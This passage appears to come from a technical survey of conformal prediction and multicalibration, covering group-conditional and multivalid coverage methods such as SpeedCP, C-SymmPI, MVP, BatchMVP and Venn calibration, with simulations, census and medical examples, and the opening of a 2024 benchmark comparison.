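The Communities and Crime dataset records the violent crime rate of American communities. Gibbs and colleagues used linear regression to predict this rate from population, unemployment, median income, two age measures and the percentages of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian residents. They put a constant and the four racial percentages into the linear part of the threshold and used a Gaussian kernel on all the features. Each of 200 random splits had 650 communities for training, 650 for calibration and 694 for testing. The target coverage was 90%.

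When the weight is the percentage of Black residents, a community that is 40% Black counts four times as much as one that is 10% Black. The new method reached the target coverage under this weight, under the other three racial weights and with equal weights. Split conformal prediction reached it only with equal weights. The new method also improved coverage in communities with an especially high share of one racial group, including the top tenth, even though the class contained no indicators for them. The theorem does not guarantee this improvement, but it is plausible because the linear weights already count such communities more heavily.

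The estimates of local coverage were perhaps more useful. They showed that the sets would cover too few of the older communities and too many of those with high incomes. Gibbs and colleagues compared estimated and actual coverage around two chosen communities and found close agreement. However, the neighbourhoods were broad, with an effective sample size of about 275 out of 694, so the test provides little evidence about coverage for communities that closely resemble a given one.

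Localized conformal prediction, an older method that gives more weight to calibration cases near the new one, had similar coverage around the same two communities. It also missed the target there, but it does not estimate the error. An analyst who relied on its asymptotic theory might have expected exact coverage.

Gibbs and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation on the calibration data, although their theorem assumes $\lambda$ is fixed beforehand. In a separate simulation with 200 calibration cases and 50 features, choosing $\lambda$ this way hardly affected marginal coverage.

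Their second dataset, RxRx1, consists of microscope images of cells that received one of 1,339 genetic treatments. The images come from 51 experiments on four types of cell, and small differences in how laboratories carry out experiments make some images harder to classify. Gibbs and colleagues learned suitable weight functions from the images, because calibrating separately for each experiment would not help with an image from an unknown experiment.

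A neural network trained on 37 experiments predicted the treatment. The researchers used half of the images from the other 14 experiments for testing, a quarter for calibration, and a quarter to train a second model, which estimated the probability that an image came from each experiment. These probabilities were the features in an unpenalised linear threshold. With a 90% coverage target, the coverage of split conformal prediction varied widely across experiments and cell types, while the new method performed well on all of them.

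The theorem guarantees coverage under weights built from the estimated probabilities, but not within the actual experiments, so good coverage in each experiment depended on the second model distinguishing the experiments from one another. Using the main directions of variation in the network's internal representation as features instead gave nearly identical results.

### Faster computation

Kernel thresholds are slow to compute because, for every new case, the binary search of Gibbs and colleagues fits another kernel regression on $n+1$ cases for each guess. *SpeedCP* (Liu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) avoids the repeated fits by tracking how the solution changes as the guessed score rises.

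Each case has a multiplier, which the randomised method also uses. The multiplier is fixed unless the case's score lies exactly on the threshold, and usually few scores do. As the guess rises, the multipliers of those few cases change linearly until a case reaches or leaves the threshold. The algorithm calculates where that next happens, jumps there, and solves a small system of equations to find the new rates of change. It stops when the new case's multiplier reaches the cut-off for inclusion. A similar calculation gives the solutions for all values of $\lambda$, so the user can tune $\lambda$ without a grid search, although tuning the kernel's bandwidth still requires one.

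Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm on three collections of molecules, with a neural network predicting a chemical property. They compressed the network's 64 internal features to three and used random subsamples of 2,000 molecules. The table compares the average size of the prediction sets and the running time.

| Dataset | Set size, SpeedCP | Set size, Gibbs and colleagues | Set size, split conformal | Seconds, SpeedCP | Seconds, Gibbs and colleagues |
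|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 | 1.14 | 1.92 | 1.12 | 31 | 1,531 |
| QM7b | 0.90 | 1.45 | 1.00 | 33 | 1,890 |
| ESOL | 1.79 | 2.68 | 1.80 | 15 | 625 |

SpeedCP was 40 to 57 times as fast as the older implementation. It kept coverage close to 90% in each of several regions of the compressed feature space, while split conformal prediction produced sets of about the same size but fell short of 90% in some regions. The older implementation solves the same kind of optimisation problem, and Liu and colleagues attribute its wider sets to a solver that returns conservative approximations. The shorter intervals therefore come from better computation and tuning, and the coverage theorem is essentially the same.

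Compressing the features also means that the guarantee applies to cases that are close together after compression, which may include patients or molecules that differ in important ways. A poor compression can make the sets wider but does not invalidate the guarantee.

The gain over split conformal prediction can also be small. On brain scans with a 90% target, split conformal prediction covered 88.8% of scans predicted "healthy" and 90.3% of those predicted "tumour". SpeedCP with an indicator for each predicted label covered 90.2% and 90.1%. Its sets were smaller on average, but it took 270 seconds, while split conformal prediction took less than a hundredth of a second.

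### Clustered data

The methods so far assume that all cases are exchangeable, which is doubtful if patients come from different clinics. Patients at the same clinic may resemble each other more than patients from different clinics do, so swapping patients between clinics can change the distribution of the data. It may still be reasonable to assume that neither the order of patients within a clinic nor the order of the clinics matters.

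Shen and Yu extend the penalised fit to data with such symmetries in a method called C-SymmPI. Instead of averaging the pinball loss over all cases equally, they average it over every rearrangement that leaves the distribution unchanged. For $K$ clinics with $n_1,\dots,n_K$ patients, this amounts to minimising

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac1{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\ell_\alpha\big(q(X_{ij}),S_{ij}\big)+R(q),$$

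which gives every clinic the same total weight. The weighted coverage error is again at most the size of the penalty's slope plus an interpolation term. If all cases are exchangeable, the method reduces to that of Gibbs and colleagues. If the assumed symmetry holds only approximately, the bound has an extra term for how much the rearrangements change the distribution.

Shen and Yu simulated five clusters of about 100 cases each. The outcome was proportional to a feature $x$ between −0.5 and 0.5, with a different slope in each cluster and more noise further from zero. They compared C-SymmPI with SymmPI, an earlier method that accounts for the clusters but gives intervals of constant width, and with the method of Gibbs and colleagues applied to the pooled data. The table shows coverage at a 90% target, with the average interval length in brackets.

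| Cases | C-SymmPI | SymmPI | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.7% (0.46) | 91.0% (0.59) | 90.9% (0.71) |
| $x$ within 0.1 of zero | 93.2% (0.13) | 100% (0.59) | 93.8% (0.20) |
| $x$ more than 0.3 from zero | 89.8% (0.82) | 76.4% (0.59) | 88.7% (1.27) |

The constant-width intervals were much too short where the noise was greatest. Pooling the data gave coverage similar to C-SymmPI's but longer intervals. Much of the extra length probably comes from the predictors, because C-SymmPI used a separate regression for each cluster and the pooled method used one for all clusters.

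Shen and Yu also analysed a trial of a behavioural therapy for chronic pain, in which 106 healthcare providers were randomly assigned to offer either the therapy or usual care. Their 90% intervals for the therapy's effect on an individual patient averaged 4.39 points in length on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.91 for an earlier method with only marginal coverage. For the average effect at one provider, their intervals were slightly shorter at the 90% level but longer at 80% (3.35 against 2.87). No patient received both treatments, so nobody can check how often these intervals contained the true effect.

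### Drawing the weight function at random

Lee and Ren take a different approach, which requires good coverage under most weight functions instead of all of them. The user chooses a probability distribution over the class, for example by placing a kernel at a randomly selected patient. Each weight function $f$ has a weighted miss rate

$$\bar\alpha(f)=\frac{\mathbb E[f(X)\,\alpha(X)]}{\mathbb E[f(X)]},$$

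where $\alpha(x)$ is the miss rate at $x$ after the actual calibration. The target is a bound on its $L^k$ norm,

$$\big(\mathbb E[\bar\alpha(f)^k]\big)^{1/k}\le\alpha ,$$

with the average taken over weight functions and datasets. For $k=1$, only the average weighted miss rate has to be at most $\alpha$. A larger $k$ counts high miss rates more heavily and comes closer to requiring $\bar\alpha(f)\le\alpha$ for every $f$.

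In the hospital's original intervals, 20% of patients had a miss rate of 40% and the rest had 2.5%. The average is 10%. If the weight functions are the indicators of the two groups, drawn in proportion to their size, the $L^2$ norm is

$$\sqrt{0.2\times0.40^2+0.8\times0.025^2}\approx0.18,$$

so the intervals fail the test for $k=2$. However, a miss rate of 22% for variable patients could pass if the intervals hardly ever missed anyone else. For a group of 1%, drawn equally rarely, the test imposes no limit at all. A hospital that is worried about a small group should therefore draw its weight function more often.

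To control $\bar\alpha(f)^2$, the method has to estimate the square of a miss rate. One calibration case per weight function is not enough, because a miss counts as 1 and a hit as 0, and squaring these values changes nothing. But the chance that two independent cases both miss is the square of the miss rate. Lee and Ren therefore divide the calibration cases into $m=\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ pairs and proceed as follows:

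1. Draw a weight function $f_i$ for each pair and one more, $f$, for the new case.
2. Divide each function by an estimate of its average, computed from the features of the training data. Call the results $\tilde f_i$ and $\tilde f$.
3. Choose the smallest threshold at which

$$\frac{B+\sum_{i=1}^m w_i M_i}{\sum_{i=1}^m w_i}\le\alpha^2 .$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of pair $i$, the product of the values of $\tilde f_i$ at its two cases, and $M_i$ is 1 if both scores are above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The term $B$ allows for the worst result from one further pair, made up of the new case and an imaginary partner, in which both miss and both have the largest possible weight. If all weights equal 1, then $B=1$, and with 2,000 calibration cases and $\alpha=0.1$ the method chooses the lowest threshold at which at most nine of the 1,000 pairs contain two misses.

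The proof compares the actual threshold with one chosen from all $m+1$ pairs, as if the outcomes of the further pair were known. This second threshold treats all pairs alike, so by exchangeability its expected weighted rate of double misses in the further pair is at most $\alpha^2$. The actual threshold is computed for the worst case of the further pair, so it is at least as high and cannot produce more misses. The $L^2$ guarantee is exact for any sample size and any distribution of the data, with the estimated averages from step 2 in place of the true ones. It applies to any class of bounded, nonnegative weight functions from which one can draw at random.

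The guarantee also limits how often the weighted miss rate is high. By Markov's inequality,

$$\mathbb P\big(\bar\alpha(f)\ge\epsilon\big)\le\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\epsilon}\Big)^k .$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and $k=2$, the chance that the weighted miss rate reaches 20% is at most 25%. For $k=3$ this bound falls to 12.5%, but the method then needs groups of three cases and compares triple misses with $\alpha^3=0.001$. Even with equal weights and no triple misses, a finite threshold requires 1,000 triples, or 3,000 calibration cases. The requirement is 200 cases for $k=2$ and 500,000 for $k=5$. Lee and Ren recommend $k=2$ for most purposes.

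The method's main weakness is that it uses the same threshold for every case. Lowering the miss rate for the hospital's variable patients would also widen the intervals of stable patients, who already have more coverage than they need. A good conformity score therefore still matters. In one simulation, the outcome's standard deviation was five times as large for a fifth of the cases, and the target miss rate was 20%. With absolute errors as scores, split conformal prediction missed too often for some cases, and the new method corrected this with wider sets. When the score came from estimated quantiles, the two methods gave similar sets.

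In a second simulation, with ten features and 2,000 calibration cases, the $L^2$ norm of the kernel-weighted miss rates was very close to the target at every level from 5% to 30%. Miss rates at individual points were also near the target on average but varied more.

Lee and Ren then predicted the number of growth rings in 4,177 abalones from their sex and physical measurements. They used 676 animals for training, 2,000 for calibration, 1,001 as centres for the kernels and 500 for testing. The new method kept the estimated $L^2$ norm within the target at every bandwidth tested, while split conformal prediction came close only with wide kernels, for which the weighted miss rate is nearly the marginal one. With narrower kernels, the new method's weighted miss rates were almost all below the target. Lee and Ren caution against ranking methods by such results, because raising the threshold can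 improve any method's apparent conditional coverage.

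## Multivalid coverage: correct also at each threshold

A method that returns the set of all possible outcomes with probability 90%, and the empty set otherwise, has exact conditional coverage but gives a doctor no information. A guarantee that holds after a single calibration rules out a method that makes this random choice once for all patients, but not one that makes it separately for each patient, which still covers 90% of patients after any calibration.

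The method doesn't need randomness. Suppose a rule returns the empty set for patients whose record number ends in 7 and the full set for everyone else. This rule has 90% coverage in any group where a tenth of the record numbers end in 7.

The thresholds give such methods away. A full set has an infinite threshold, and an empty set has a threshold below every possible score. Coverage is 100% among patients with the infinite threshold and 0% among the rest, so it is not 90% at either value. Multivalid coverage therefore requires

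$$\mathbb P\big(Y\in C(X)\mid X\in G,\ q(X)=v\big)=1-\alpha$$

for every group $G$ on the list and every value $v$ that the threshold $q(X)$ takes. Too much coverage at a threshold violates the condition as much as too little. If an interval of 130 plus or minus 14 has this property, a patient can read the 90% as a statement about people with the same margin of 14, in any listed group the patient belongs to.

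A single threshold for everybody satisfies the condition over the whole population, just as always forecasting the yearly average is calibrated. The condition is harder to satisfy when there are several groups or thresholds. In the earlier hospital example, BatchGCP had the right coverage in all three groups (everyone, variable patients and kidney patients), but coverage was 80% at a threshold of 8, 100% at 20 and 80% at 32.

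For an approximate version, Jung and colleagues square the coverage errors and add them up. A threshold function is quantile multicalibrated with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if, for every group,

$$\sum_v \mathbb P\big(X\in G,\ q(X)=v\big)\,\Big(\mathbb P\big(Y\in C(X)\mid X\in G,\ q(X)=v\big)-(1-\alpha)\Big)^2\le\varepsilon .$$

If group members with a particular threshold make up a share $p$ of the population, their coverage can be off by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/p}$. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the bound is 5 percentage points for a share of 4% and 10 points for a share of 1%.

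### Intervals from predicted variances

The earliest multivalid intervals did not use thresholds. They relied on Chebyshev's inequality, which says that an outcome with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ is at least $t$ away from its mean with probability at most $\sigma^2/t^2$, whatever its distribution. Setting this probability to $\alpha$ gives the interval

$$\mu\pm\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\alpha},$$

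which contains the outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Nobody knows the true mean and variance for an individual patient, but Jung, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation*, show that suitably multicalibrated estimates can take their place.

For variance predictions to be multicalibrated, the paper requires the mean and variance to be right among members of each group who share both a predicted mean and a predicted variance. Members must share a predicted mean because differences in their means add to the variance within the group. Suppose the outcome is always 0 for half of a group and always 1 for the other half. Each person's outcome has a variance of zero, but the variance within the group is 1/4, so a rule that compared the average predicted variance with the group's variance would reject even the correct predictions. Chebyshev's inequality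 applies to the people who share both predictions, taken together, so their intervals contain at least $1-\alpha$ of their outcomes.

The mean and variance estimates depend on each other. A variance is an average squared distance from the mean, so it can't be corrected before the mean is known. But the means must be right on sets of people that the variance estimates define. The algorithm therefore alternates between correcting the means and correcting the variances, and it provably stops after a limited number of rounds.

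The main drawback is overcoverage, because Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution. For 90% coverage, the interval extends 3.16 standard deviations to each side. If outcomes are normally distributed, 1.64 would be enough, and the longer interval covers 99.8% of them. Using higher moments reduces the overcoverage somewhat. With the fourth moment, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, the interval for normal outcomes extends 2.34 standard deviations to each side and covers 98.1%.

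### Predicting against an adversary

Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Online Multivalid Learning*, aim for coverage that is neither too low nor too high, without assuming exchangeable data. They are motivated by the start of a pandemic, when doctors need predictions before they have much data, the disease keeps reaching new populations, and treatment keeps improving. In each round, an adversary who knows the whole history chooses the distribution of the next patient's features and outcome. The forecaster sees the features, announces an interval, and then learns the outcome. The target is correct coverage over the rounds that actually occurred, within each group and for each announced interval.

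For each combination of group and interval, let $V$ be the number of hits so far minus the number expected at the target rate. The forecaster tracks the total of

$$e^{\eta V}+e^{-\eta V}$$

over all combinations, where $\eta$ is a small constant. This total becomes huge if any single $V$ moves far from zero in either direction, so keeping it small keeps every coverage error small. If the forecaster knew the adversary's distribution for the next round, an interval with the right coverage would keep the total from growing much. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that some random choice of interval does equally well without this knowledge.

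This random choice is hard to find, however, because an interval has two endpoints. Gupta and colleagues must solve a large linear program in every round with the ellipsoid method, which runs in polynomial time but is too slow in practice. Their guarantee is also weak for rare combinations. If a combination occurs in $n$ of $T$ rounds, the guarantee allows a coverage error of order $\sqrt T/n$. For $n=100$ and $T=10{,}000$ this equals 1, which no coverage error can exceed anyway.

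Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, solve both problems with an algorithm called MVP, short for "multivalid predictor". They build prediction sets from a conformity score, so the only number to choose is the threshold. MVP divides the range of thresholds into bins. For each new patient, it does the following:

1. For each bin, combine the past coverage errors of thresholds in that bin over all the groups the patient belongs to. The total is positive if these thresholds have covered too often and negative if they have covered too rarely.
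2. If every total is positive, use the lowest possible threshold. If every total is negative, use the highest.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring bins whose totals have opposite signs, and choose at random between their common border and a point just below it.

The two candidate thresholds in step 3 are practically the same number, but they count towards different bins. If the totals are $+3$ and $-1$, MVP chooses the first bin with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4, since

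$$\tfrac14\times 3+\tfrac34\times(-1)=0 .$$

Whether the new outcome is a hit or a miss, its expected effects on the two bins cancel to first order, so the total loss hardly grows. The patient's prediction set is almost the same whichever bin is chosen, so this randomisation is harmless, unlike a random choice between the set of all outcomes and the empty set.

The coverage error for each group and bin now shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of rounds with that group and bin. This is the best possible rate, because chance alone causes errors of that size. But the constant is large. With 20 groups and 40 bins, the bound is vacuous for a combination until it has occurred more than 20,000 times. Bastani and colleagues believe the dependence on the number of groups and bins is an artifact of their proof.

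MVP can also train its model on all past data, because it doesn't need a separate calibration set. In a simulated regression with 300 features and 2,000 rounds, repeated 500 times, split conformal prediction had to reserve half the data for calibration. MVP's coverage stayed closer to 90%, and its intervals were shorter.

Bastani and colleagues compared MVP with adaptive conformal inference on 20 years of stock returns. Adaptive conformal inference, an algorithm by Gibbs and Candès, guarantees the right overall coverage on any sequence of data. Both did well on the original returns. The researchers then sorted the days by conformity score, so that every day was harder than all the days before it. Like the full-or-empty method, adaptive conformal inference kept its overall coverage by returning the widest possible interval on most days and a short interval that missed on some others. MVP instead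 raised its thresholds as the scores rose.

In another version of the test, the groups were all trading days, every second day, every third day and so on up to every twentieth, with more noise on days that belonged to more groups. Adaptive conformal inference fell short of its target in most groups, by 10 to 20 percentage points in some, while MVP was close to the target in every group.

### BatchMVP

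MVP needs to learn each outcome soon after predicting it. A hospital that predicts five-year survival can't wait that long, and has to set its thresholds from past patients. One could run an online algorithm through the past data, save its state after every round, and pick a saved state at random for each new patient, but Jung and colleagues consider this impractical. They propose BatchMVP instead, which corrects a threshold function in the way that multicalibration corrects probabilities:

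1. Scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1, start from any threshold function, and round its values to multiples of $1/m$.
2. For each group and each threshold value, find the share of cases with that combination and their coverage error.
3. Stop if every group meets the tolerance $\varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise, take the combination with the largest product of share and squared error. Shift the threshold of these cases by the multiple of $1/m$ that brings their coverage closest to $1-\alpha$, and return to step 2.

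The table applies this to the hospital's four equally common kinds of patient, in the original units, with thresholds rounded to whole numbers. The four kinds have scores spread evenly over 0 to 10, 0 to 20, 0 to 20 and 0 to 40. The starting threshold of 24 gives 90% coverage overall.

| Correction | Neither | Variable only | Kidney only | Both | Average pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 2.075 |
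| Variable patients at 24, raise to 32 | 24 | 32 | 24 | 32 | 1.875 |
| Everyone at 24, lower to 16 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 32 | 1.575 |
| Kidney patients at 16, raise to 18 | 16 | 32 | 18 | 32 | 1.550 |
| Kidney patients at 32, raise to 36 | 16 | 32 | 18 | 36 | 1.500 |
| Everyone at 16, lower to 9 | 9 | 32 | 18 | 36 | 1.338 |
| Everyone at 32, lower to 18 | 9 | 18 | 18 | 36 | 1.013 |

All four kinds of patient end up with 90% coverage, although "both conditions" was not one of the listed groups. The algorithm would have needed only three corrections if it had started from BatchGCP's thresholds of 8, 20, 20 and 32. As with multicalibrated probabilities, errors can still cancel out among patients who share the same groups and the same threshold.

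The pinball loss falls at every step, which is why the algorithm must stop. Consider a combination that makes up a share $p$ of the population and whose coverage is too low by $e$. As its threshold rises, the average pinball loss among these cases changes at a rate equal to coverage minus $1-\alpha$. This rate starts at $-e$ and reaches zero when coverage is right. Suppose that no interval of width $w$ contains more than a fraction $\rho w$ of the scores. Coverage then rises by at most $\rho$ per unit of threshold, so the shift has to be at least $e/\rho$ long. The total reduction in loss is at least the area of a triangle with height $e$ and base $e/\rho$:

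$$\frac12\cdot e\cdot\frac e\rho=\frac{e^2}{2\rho}.$$

The same holds for coverage that is too high. Averaged over the whole population, the loss falls by at least $pe^2/2\rho$.

If some group violates the tolerance, its values of $pe^2$ add up to more than $\varepsilon$ over the $m+1$ possible thresholds, so the largest is at least $\varepsilon/(m+1)$. Rounding the new threshold gives back at most $\rho/2m^2$ of the gain. With $m=8\rho^2/\varepsilon$, each round still lowers the loss by

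$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2\rho(m+1)}-\frac{\rho}{2m^2}\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon^2}{32\rho^3}.$$

The average pinball loss lies between 0 and 1, so there can be at most $32\rho^3/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

For $\rho=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, that allows 256 million rounds. In experiments by Jung and colleagues, the algorithm usually stopped within a few dozen rounds.

The algorithm measures the frequencies on one calibration sample and reuses that sample in every round, whereas the calculation so far treats them as known. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues handled this reuse by adding noise. Jung and colleagues instead count the threshold functions that the algorithm could produce. Each correction consists of a group, a current threshold and a shift. With 20 groups and $m=100$, there are $20\times101^2=204{,}020$ possible corrections per round, and at most $204{,}020^T$ possible results after $T$ rounds.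 The logarithm of this number grows only in proportion to $T$, so with enough data the measured coverage is close to the true coverage for all possible results at once.

This proof requires on the order of $\varepsilon^{-6}$ calibration cases. Its bound is uninformative even with a realistic number of rounds. For 40,000 calibration cases, seven groups, $\rho=2$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 11 rounds, the bound on the squared coverage error exceeds 30, although that error can never exceed 0.81 at a 90% target. As with BatchGCP, the method works far better than its proof guarantees. The best possible methods need only about $e^{-3}$ cases for an average coverage error of $e$, as for multicalibrated probabilities.

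### Why the scores must be spread out

Besides speeding up the proof, the constant $\rho$ limits how concentrated the scores are, and threshold calibration is impossible without some such limit. Suppose a model's error is exactly 5 units for every patient. A threshold of 5 or more covers everyone, and a lower one covers nobody, so no threshold has 90% coverage. Choosing randomly between the two kinds of threshold would give 90% on average, but this is the full-or-empty method again. Bastani and colleagues use an example like this one to prove the impossibility.

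They regard the limit as mild because one can add a little random noise to the scores. If the noise spreads the errors evenly between 5 and 5.01, a threshold of 5.009 has exactly 90% coverage. This is a reasonable solution when scores coincide only because of rounding. In the extreme example, though, whether a patient's true outcome is in the set depends only on the noise, so the choice between hit and miss is still arbitrary, but is now made through the score instead of the threshold. When many scores are truly equal, it may be better to accept some overcoverage.

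### Simulations and census data

Jung and colleagues compared BatchGCP, BatchMVP, split conformal prediction and the widest-threshold method of Barber and colleagues, all with a 90% coverage target. In the simulation with 20 groups described earlier, BatchMVP's group coverage differed from the target by up to 1 percentage point, slightly worse than BatchGCP's. Split conformal prediction covered too few cases in the noisy groups and too many in the others. BatchMVP needed 46 rounds on average.

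The researchers also measured coverage for each combination of group and threshold. With BatchMVP, large errors occurred only in combinations with few cases, as its definition allows. With split conformal prediction and the widest-threshold method, coverage was far from the target even in some of the most common combinations. BatchGCP was almost as well calibrated as BatchMVP, although nothing in its design ensures this. This is probably because each feature in the simulation added a fixed amount to the variance of the outcome, so a sum with one term per group came close to the true quantile. In the hospital example, however, each condition doubles the spread of the scores, so a sum fits poorly.

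A second simulation used the whole numbers from 1 to 4,999 as cases and the multiples of each number from 1 to 15 as groups. Both methods had squared calibration errors of around 0.001, which corresponds to a typical coverage error of about 3 percentage points. BatchMVP's group coverage varied less from run to run.

For a test on real data, Jung and colleagues predicted people's incomes from the 2018 American Community Survey in each of the ten largest US states. The seven groups were the five most common race categories and the two sexes. They split the data randomly 50 times, each time using 60% for training the model, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. BatchMVP used thresholds in steps of 1/300. The results for California were as follows.

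| Method | Coverage within groups | Calibration at each threshold | Size of the sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | Too low in some groups, too high in others | Good in some groups, much worse in others | One size for everyone |
| Widest threshold | Far too high in two of the seven groups | Good in some groups, much worse in others | Generally much larger |
| BatchGCP | Nearly perfect, slightly the best | Worse than BatchMVP | Varies with group |
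| BatchMVP | Nearly perfect | Very low error in every group | Varies with group and threshold |

BatchMVP stopped after an average of 10.6 rounds in California. In the other nine states, the average ranged from 9.7 in Illinois to 13.2 in North Carolina. Calibration took only a few seconds on datasets with tens of thousands of people. BatchMVP gave better calibrated thresholds with almost no extra computing time, though its group coverage was very slightly less accurate. The test used only a few large groups, so it gives little evidence about how the method performs on long lists of small groups.

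### The need for a limited number of thresholds

BatchMVP allows only a finite number of thresholds. *HappyMap* proves that some such restriction is unavoidable without assumptions about the data. If a method's thresholds vary continuously, so that each exact value has probability zero, it can guarantee threshold-calibrated coverage for every distribution only if its intervals have infinite length at almost every threshold.

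The proof follows the one for conditional coverage, but uses a narrow range of thresholds instead of a small region of the feature space. Marginal coverage doesn't have this problem because changing the outcomes of one case in a million hardly alters the average, so split conformal prediction can keep its intervals finite.

One of two solutions is to allow only certain threshold values, so that many cases share each of them. Using fewer thresholds makes the coverage estimates more precise, but the intervals adapt less closely to each patient. If a group has 2,000 calibration cases spread evenly over 100 thresholds, each threshold has 20 cases, and the standard error of its measured coverage is 6.7 percentage points. With ten thresholds, the standard error is 2.1 points.

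If we instead assume some regularity in the data, threshold calibration can guarantee that intervals are not too long. Suppose the outcome lies between −1 and 1 and the score is its absolute value. Any threshold of 1 or more covers every outcome, which is more than 90%, so a threshold-calibrated interval must be shorter than 2, a limit that marginal coverage does not impose.

### Conformal prediction as Venn calibration

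BatchMVP and MVP lack the exact finite-sample guarantee of conformal prediction. Van der Laan and Alaa recover a modified form of it by extending Venn calibration, which Vovk and others introduced in 2003 for yes-or-no outcomes.

Suppose a model sorts patients into risk bins, and seven of the nine calibration patients in a new patient's bin had the event. Venn calibration adds the new patient to the bin and tries both possible outcomes. The frequency in the bin is 7 in 10 if the new patient does not have the event and 8 in 10 if they do, so the method reports both 0.7 and 0.8. One of these numbers is based on the patient's true outcome. By exchangeability, that number is perfectly calibrated on average over calibration samples, but nobody knows in advance which one it is.

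The frequency in a bin is the number that minimises the squared loss. Van der Laan and Alaa replace this loss with the pinball loss of a conformity score, so that the fitted number is a quantile of the scores. They then fit a threshold for each candidate outcome, as Gibbs and colleagues do. Different ways of fitting give different conformal methods:

| What the fit can adjust | Resulting method |
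|---|---|
| One constant for everyone | Conformal prediction with marginal coverage |
| One constant for each of several disjoint groups | Mondrian conformal prediction |
| Any function in a linear class, added to an existing model | The method of Gibbs and colleagues |
| One constant for each bin of predicted thresholds | A new method with threshold-calibrated coverage |

Van der Laan and Alaa call the version with a linear class "Venn multicalibration", but its weights depend only on the features, so it guarantees multiaccuracy rather than multicalibration. Threshold calibration comes from binning the predictions. Their new method provides it for the whole population, but not within each listed group.

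By the theorem for the new method, coverage given the threshold fitted with the true outcome is exactly $1-\alpha$ without ties and at least $1-\alpha$ with them. This is consistent with the limit in *HappyMap* because the guarantee conditions on a threshold that the user cannot compute before learning the outcome. With many calibration cases, one more outcome changes the fit little, so the thresholds a user can see are nearly the same as that one.

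In their experiments, van der Laan and Alaa chose the bins with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting threshold that never falls as the model's predicted threshold rises. They compared this version with split conformal prediction and a symmetric form of conformalized quantile regression on 100 random splits of each of six datasets. All three methods had average coverage of 90%. The table shows the average shortfall in coverage at a given threshold, in percentage points, with the average interval width in brackets.

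| Dataset | Split conformal | Conformalized quantile regression | Venn calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 10.0 (140) | 3.1 (98) | 1.9 (100) |
| Proteins | 5.3 (15) | 2.0 (14) | 1.7 (14) |
| School test scores | 2.0 (780) | 2.6 (780) | 2.4 (780) |
| Medical care | 5.2 (2.9) | 2.0 (2.7) | 1.8 (2.8) |
| Concrete strength | 5.7 (18) | 3.7 (16) | 3.5 (17) |
| Crime rates | 5.8 (0.46) | 3.1 (0.38) | 2.8 (0.40) |

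To make the methods comparable, the shortfall is measured among cases with similar Venn-calibrated thresholds, even for split conformal prediction, which gives everyone the same threshold. Most of the improvement comes from letting the interval width vary, which quantile regression already does. Venn calibration reduces the remaining error by 0.2 to 1.2 points, with intervals about as wide or slightly wider. For the school test scores, split conformal prediction did best, probably because the uncertainty differed little between pupils, so varying the width could help little.

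### When the stronger guarantee is worth it

Threshold calibration matters most when people act on the width of an interval. Suppose a hospital discharges patients whose predicted blood pressure has a margin of less than 10 units and keeps the others for observation. The hospital is selecting patients by their threshold, so 90% coverage over all patients, or over all kidney patients, doesn't guarantee 90% coverage among those it discharges. In the BatchGCP example, the patients with the narrowest intervals had only 80% coverage. A hospital that shows doctors the interval but doesn't base decisions on its width has less reason to require the stronger guarantee.

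Multivalid coverage is also valuable for data that change unpredictably over time. Without exchangeability, useless prediction sets can easily satisfy a guarantee of overall coverage, as happened with the sorted stock returns. MVP takes little compute, so the main question in this setting is whether outcomes arrive quickly enough.

For fixed data, the main drawback of multivalid coverage is that it needs a larger sample. Ignoring constants and the number of groups, an average coverage error of 2 percentage points takes on the order of 2,500 cases for group coverage and 125,000 for multivalid coverage. These are worst-case rates, and the census results suggest that ordinary data can need far fewer cases. But a hospital with 500 calibration patients and 20 groups would mostly be fitting noise if it also tried to correct 100 thresholds. It would do better to use a good conformity score and the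 method of Gibbs and colleagues, which keeps each listed group's coverage, averaged over calibration samples, at or above the target.

With tens of thousands of cases, it makes sense to start with BatchGCP and check its coverage at each threshold on held-out data. If the errors are too large to be due to chance, BatchMVP can then adjust BatchGCP's thresholds, since it accepts any starting thresholds.

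## Tests on tabular data, images and language models

Worst-case bounds do not show whether multicalibration improves ordinary models enough to justify the training data it uses. The broadest comparison, from 2024, suggested that it does not for many models. Later tests with larger datasets and faster algorithms have produced more favourable results, although most were run by the methods' developers.

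### The 2024 comparison

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two image and two text datasets. For each dataset they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as "Black women" or "married, over 60", each containing more than 0.5% of the cases. They compared uncorrected models with models corrected in two ways. The first was ordinary recalibration, such as isotonic regression, which adjusts all predictions together and ignores groups. The second was multicalibration on held-out data, using either the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues or a newer family of algorithms based on two-player games.

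The main measure was a smoothed version of the expected calibration error in the worst group. These are the results for MEPS, a survey of about 11,000 people's medical care.

| Model | Uncorrected | Isotonic regression | Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | Game-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
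| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

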